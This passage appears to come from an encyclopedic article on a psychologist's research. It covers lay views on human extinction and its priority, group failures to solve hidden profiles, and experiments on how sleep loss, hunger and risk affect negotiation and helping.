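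Faber has since worked on attitudes to future people with Schubert, Caviola and Savulescu. In *Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism* (2025), they asked Americans to choose between a charity for their compatriots and one that helps whoever needs the money most, in any country. The further in the future the beneficiaries lived, the more participants favoured the global charity. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers told participants to assume that the United States would still exist. People who put compatriots before foreigners were also more likely to put current people before future ones. This suggests that people give less weight to future people partly out of favouritism, like preferring one's own country, and not just through oversight.

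### Likelihood and priority

People who think human extinction would be terrible may still want governments to spend money on other things. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied these priorities without Faber in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, using data they collected between July 2022 and March 2024. They asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely human extinction is this century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, but the difference was not statistically significant.

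They also asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answers in the two countries were 30% and 40%. Most participants in both countries set a threshold above their own estimate of the likelihood of extinction, so by their own standards it was not likely enough for preventing it to be the highest priority.

These thresholds are high, since even a 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, before counting anyone not yet born. Participants were also inconsistent about how much priority extinction should get. When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness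 and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. They also disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. The researchers hoped the comparison would make participants notice how much more is at stake in extinction. The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how participants divided resources between extinction risks and current issues.

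In the other experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, the likelihood of an outcome multiplied by its size. They practised on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use the method for the remaining questions. The trained and untrained groups barely differed in their priorities, averaging −0.69 and −0.68 on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the current issue) to 3 (strongly prioritise extinction risks). The training lowered the median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from 12% to 5%, which if anything weakens the case for prioritising extinction risks.

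Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. On the same scale, the untrained group scored −0.68 and the control group in the city experiment scored 0.54. Both groups were Americans recruited through the same website within a few months of each other, but participants in the city experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. The context of the question may matter more than either lesson the researchers tried to teach.

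The failure of the training bears on the 2019 paper's suggestion that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully. Besides the reminder, Schubert and colleagues relied on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind. Higher scorers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but the relationship was weak, with an odds ratio of 1.2 in the American sample, where 1 would mean no relationship. (The paper prints 1.6 for the British sample, probably a misprint, since the coefficient beside it implies about 1.16.) People who do well on the test may also differ from others in many other ways, so the correlation does not show that reflecting would change anyone's mind.

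The newer results are a reason to be more sceptical of the suggestion, but they do not refute it, because the two papers measure different things. Schubert and colleagues asked how bad extinction would be compared with near-extinction, while Coleman and colleagues asked how much priority to give to preventing it. A person can agree with Parfit and still put healthcare first, perhaps because they doubt that governments know how to reduce the risk. Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today can learn to calculate expected value without coming closer to Parfit's view. A better test would give people arguments on both sides and time to think, then ask them Parfit's question.

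Coleman and colleagues' findings count more strongly against another suggestion in the 2019 paper, that the public's view of extinction could partly explain why society spends so little on preventing it. The median American in their first survey thought that 2% of global income goes to reducing extinction risks and that 11% should. If people already want far more spending than they think there is, their answer to Parfit's question is probably not what keeps spending low.

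More recent polling on AI shows a similar gap between what people believe and what they prioritise. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### AI and policy

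Schubert and colleagues say little about AI in their 2019 study. In the introduction, they write that the risks of extinction come from existing technologies such as nuclear weapons and from emerging ones such as synthetic biology and AI. They did not tell participants what caused the catastrophes, so the results cannot show whether people would judge extinction by AI differently from extinction by a virus.

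If extinction is uniquely bad, they write, society should arguably invest much more in preventing it, take a more cautious approach to technology, and be ready to make substantial sacrifices if necessary. They do not claim to have shown that it is uniquely bad, and no survey of public opinion could settle that.

Schubert gave AI more prominence in a blog post he wrote alone about the study. He opened by noting the growing attention to the threat that advanced AI and other new technologies could pose to human survival. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, republished the post nine days after the paper came out.

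Faber does not appear to have made any public statement about AI risk. Her unit's publications list at the University of Bremen contains no title by her on AI. The unit's research page gives the extinction study as an example of its work on morality, but lists no AI project among its current ones. She and Bostrom co-wrote a 2020 commentary with seven others, but it was about cognitive enhancement.

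## Experiments on group decisions and helping

In most of Faber's studies of morality, people say what they think is right or what they would do in an imagined situation. In her experiments on groups and helping, participants make actual choices, often with real money at stake. She began with group decisions, during her doctorate in Göttingen.

### Why groups miss the best option

A hidden profile is a group task in which the best option shows only when members pool information that each holds alone. Groups ought to do well at these tasks, since the members know more together than any of them does separately, but they usually choose whatever looked best to each member at the start. For 25 years, psychologists mostly blamed the discussion. Members talk about facts that everyone already knows, or start bargaining over their preferences before all the facts are out. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter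 and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, tested another explanation, which is that people stick to their first preference even after learning everything the others know. (Faulmüller is Faber's earlier surname.)

In the first experiment, 90 students chose between three candidates for a professorship, A, B and C. Each student first saw only part of the information, which made one of the three look best. The table shows what students in the third group saw, except for neutral facts such as a candidate's age.

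| Candidate | All the information | What the third group saw first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 3 negative | 4 positive, 3 negative |
| B | 5 positive, 3 negative | 4 positive, 3 negative |
| C | 5 positive, 3 negative | 5 positive, 0 negative |

A is clearly the best candidate when all the information is considered. But these students saw all of A's weaknesses and only half of A's strengths, along with all of C's strengths and none of C's weaknesses.

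After stating a preference, the students handed back their information and read the transcript of a discussion they were to imagine having with two colleagues. The transcript contained every fact about all three candidates. The colleagues confirmed any fact they also knew, and the facts they confirmed mostly favoured B. So a student who had first preferred C should have switched to B if confirmation by others determined the choice, and stayed with C if the first preference determined it.

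Most students kept their initial preference. Of those who started with C, 58% still chose C, 23% switched to A and 19% to B. Of those who started with B, 58% also kept it, even though they had their colleagues' confirmation as well, and 38% switched to A. Of those who started with A, 76% kept it. These figures cover 75 students, after the researchers excluded 15, eight of them for not forming the intended preference. The same attributes always belonged to the same candidate, so C's attributes may have been more appealing than the researchers realised.

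The second experiment, with 95 students, fixed this by rotating the information. It also replaced the transcript with three plain lists of facts. Each list made B look best, but together they showed that A was.

| How participants decided | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Alone: one list, then a preference, then the other two lists | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Alone: all three lists at once | 14 of 18 (78%) |
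| Alone: a single complete list | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| In threes: one list per member | 1 of 15 groups (7%) |
| In threes: the complete list for every member | 5 of 5 groups (100%) |

People in the first two rows read the same three lists, but those in the first row had already stated a preference after reading one of them. The researchers had also called that list "your information". People tend to trust their own information more, which may explain some of the gap.

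Faulmüller and her co-authors then worked out how groups would do if their members shared everything but judged it as the people in the first row did. If a group always adopts the right answer once any member proposes it, a group of three whose members each have a 25% chance of finding it would succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). So even under ideal conditions, 42% of groups would fail, which is the "almost half" reported in the paper. If groups go by majority vote, at least two members must find the answer, and only 16% of groups would succeed.

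The 25% comes from just 16 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%. The ideal group would fail about 80% of the time at the low end of that range and about 11% at the high end. The calculation also assumes that reading a colleague's list is as persuasive as hearing the colleague argue. The gap between 25% and 78% is evidence that first preferences matter, but "almost half" is weaker evidence of how much they matter.

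Faulmüller and colleagues think people examine facts that contradict their view more closely, and so find more faults in them, even if they aren't trying to defend it. The two experiments recorded only choices, so they don't test this directly, but participants in earlier experiments by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt rated facts that supported their first preference as better information. If this explanation is right, getting everyone on a committee to share what they know solves only part of the problem. It might also help to ask members not to pick a favourite before the meeting.

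### Sleep loss and caffeine in groups

Sleep loss makes people less attentive and slower to take in new information, but Faber, Häusser and Kerr argued that it does not necessarily make a group's decisions worse. According to Kappes's account of their reasoning in *When People Work Together is Less More or Less*, members who know that a colleague is impaired may try harder to make up for it, and the group may check its work more carefully. In the best-studied example, alcohol impairs people's decisions when they are alone, but groups that drink together have repeatedly done no worse than sober ones.

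Something that helps an individual can also hurt their group. Many people disapprove of taking Ritalin to think better, so if one member takes it, the others may feel that any success is tainted and stop trying. Kappes acknowledges that this is speculation. Caffeine doesn't have this stigma, which may be why it improves the performance of teams as well as individuals.

Working in a group can also worsen the effects of sleep loss. In-Mind's *Sleepy Politics* cites the three researchers' suggestion that tired people are more likely to forget what they wanted to say while they wait for someone else to finish. They may also make less effort when their own contribution doesn't seem to count. Tired people may also be less choosy about advice. In a 2016 experiment that Faber co-wrote, participants estimated the distances between European capitals. Those who had not slept used more advice than those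 who had. Good advice made up for their poorer estimates, but their use of advice increased most when the advice was mediocre and did not help.

*Sleep Deprivation and Negotiation* (Halfmann, Hüffmeier and colleagues, 2025), which Faber co-authored, reports three experiments with 398 participants. In the first, 40 pairs negotiated the sale of a car. The seller cared most about the interest rate and the buyer about the warranty, so both could gain if each gave way on the other's priority. Out of a possible 12,800 joint points, pairs who had stayed up all night averaged 11,780 and rested pairs 11,480, although the researchers had expected tired pairs to miss such trades.

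In the second experiment, 87 pairs negotiated a more complicated property deal, and again the tired pairs did not do reliably worse. Across all three experiments, the estimated effect was −0.07 standard deviations, slightly in favour of the tired participants. The data are also compatible with sleep loss causing a small harm, of up to about 0.19 standard deviations.

There is only weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that tired people compensated by trying harder. Tired participants reported more effort, but one of the two questions asked how hard they had tried to fight tiredness, and rested people had little tiredness to fight. Tired pairs in the property negotiation also finished more than three minutes sooner, which might mean that they were concentrating or just wanted to sleep. In the third experiment, 144 students watched a negotiation on video and proposed a deal on their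 own. Halving their sleep for two nights made no difference either, so teamwork cannot fully explain the lack of an effect.

### Hunger and stress

Several theories predict that hungry people are less willing to share what they have. Häusser and colleagues tested this in four studies with 795 participants. In the two laboratory studies, students ate nothing after ten in the evening, and the next day the researchers fed half of them before the tasks. One task was a public goods game, in which three players each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally, so a player who puts in a euro gets back only 50 cents, but each of the others also gets 50 cents.

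In the first study, 62 students had €8 each. Hungry students put in €4.52 on average, and those who had eaten put in €3.74. In the second, 103 students had €10 each. Hungry students put in €5.73 on average, and those who had eaten put in €6.04. Neither difference was statistically significant. Two other results would have been significant on their own, but did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set. Hungry students were more willing to rely on a partner in a game that paid more if both cooperated, but they gave less weight to another person's payoff when choosing between ways of dividing money.

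The other two studies took place outside the laboratory. In one, conducted with 267 students in a lecture, hungrier students were not reliably less generous. The last study recruited 363 people outside a cafeteria, before or after lunch. Some divided €6 with a stranger who had no say in the split. Hungry participants gave €2.60 on average and the others €2.67. Other people divided ten packs of nuts, giving away an average of 5.19 before lunch and 5.39 after it. The share who offered to take part in a future study without pay was similar before lunch (45%) and after it (47%).

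Combining the results, the researchers estimate that hunger reduces generosity by 0.108 standard deviations when the other person cannot respond, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.216. When the outcome depends on both people's choices, the estimated reduction is −0.076, meaning a slight increase in cooperation, but the interval runs from −0.296 to 0.143. Hunger may therefore make people a little less generous when the other person cannot respond, but the effect is too small to matter much.

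In their 2022 review, Faber and Häusser argue that the effect of stress and hunger on helping depends on the situation, because both create a need and people do whatever will meet it. On this view, a hungry person who already has food has a reason to keep it, while one who needs a partner to get food has a reason to cooperate.

This could explain why earlier studies disagree, but an account that allows for both outcomes is useful only if it predicts which one will occur. The nuts are a fair test, because they were food and the other person could not object. Hungry people should have kept clearly more of them but did not. However, they were on their way to lunch, so the nuts may not have seemed worth keeping.

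The evidence on stress is also mixed. In *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm combined 23 studies with 2,197 participants and found no overall difference between stressed and unstressed people in economic games. Helping in those games mostly means giving up money. Stress does seem to reduce helping that takes effort, according to *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*.

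### When helping is risky

People may refuse to help because they don't care about the other person or because they fear what could happen to themselves. In *When Helping is Risky*, Gross, Faber and colleagues (2021) used three tasks to separate these motives. In the main task, a participant could keep 15 units of money and leave a stranger with nothing, or try to help. Both got 13 units if helping succeeded and nothing if it failed. The chance of failure varied from 0 to 100%.

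A second task removed the risk. Where the main task offered a 50% chance of 13 units each, for example, this one offered both people 6.5 units for certain. A third task removed the other person, so participants chose between 15 units for themselves and a gamble on 26. The researchers recorded the level at which each participant stopped helping or gambling.

In the first study, 146 people made these choices. How much risk they took for themselves was unrelated to how much they helped when helping was safe (correlation −0.02). Both predicted how much they helped when helping was risky, but concern for the other person was the stronger predictor. Those who helped under risk accepted, on average, up to a 15% chance of failure.

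In the second study, 154 people took methylphenidate (Ritalin), atomoxetine (another drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. Both drugs raise levels of noradrenaline, but only methylphenidate also raises dopamine in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in risk-taking. The researchers classed 90% of the placebo group as risk-averse, compared with 78% of those on methylphenidate. People on methylphenidate also kept helping until the chance of failure was about seven percentage points higher. Atomoxetine had no detectable effect on risk aversion or helping.

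Gross and colleagues conclude that methylphenidate increased helping by changing people's attitude to risk, not their concern for others. Their data fit this but do not establish it. The increase in risky helping was only just significant (p = .047). Methylphenidate did not detectably change helping without risk, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a seven-point increase there too. The change in risk-taking also looks too small to explain the increase in risky helping. Methylphenidate raised the risk people would accept for themselves by about five points, which by the study's own model should add less than two points to risky helping.

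Faber also contributed to a much larger brain-imaging project. In *Basis functions for complex social decisions in dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025), Wittmann, Lin and colleagues scanned 56 people while they compared the scores of players in two teams. Activity in the frontal cortex reflected both how well particular players had done and differences between combinations of scores, regardless of whose scores they were.

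### Choices and predictions

Observed choices can show that people are wrong about how they and others behave. Häusser and colleagues told 197 people that participants had shared €2.67 after lunch, and paid them for accurately guessing how much hungry participants had shared. The average guess was €1.96, but the hungry participants had shared €2.60. Most of those guessing (62%) also said that they become more selfish when hungry. Questionnaires alone would have supported the common belief that hunger makes people more selfish.

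People also overestimated the effect of tiredness. In the property negotiation, rested pairs made an average joint loss of about €31,000 in the game's imaginary money. Halfmann and colleagues told 152 people this and asked how tired pairs had done. These people guessed a loss of about €120,000, but the actual loss was about €39,000.

Choices are limited evidence of motives. In the first study of risky helping, potential recipients guessed what the deciders would do, and often attributed a refusal to a lack of concern when the decider was actually avoiding risk. The researchers could tell the difference only because they had measured concern for others and attitudes to risk separately. Some of the measures in these experiments are also closer to questionnaires than to behaviour, such as agreeing to take part in an unpaid study, which requires nothing further until the day of the study.

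Most participants were students, and the stakes were small. In the first risky-helping study, someone who refused to help kept 15 units, worth €3. Gross and colleagues have in mind doctors who treat infectious patients, but a person who will risk €3 for a stranger may not be willing to risk catching Ebola. Participants also knew the exact odds, which people deciding whether to help in an emergency rarely do. Hungry participants in these studies were only as hungry as someone who has skipped breakfast, so the results are weak evidence about people who cannot afford food.

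The sleep experiments are also hard to apply to politics, where people negotiate through the night with much more at stake. In-Mind suggests that politicians who cope badly without sleep may never reach high office, in which case results from students would be a poor guide to how ministers behave. Halfmann and colleagues interviewed 22 German politicians about how they cope with lack of sleep. The interviews can suggest strategies to test but cannot show whether the politicians would have reached better agreements after a night's sleep.
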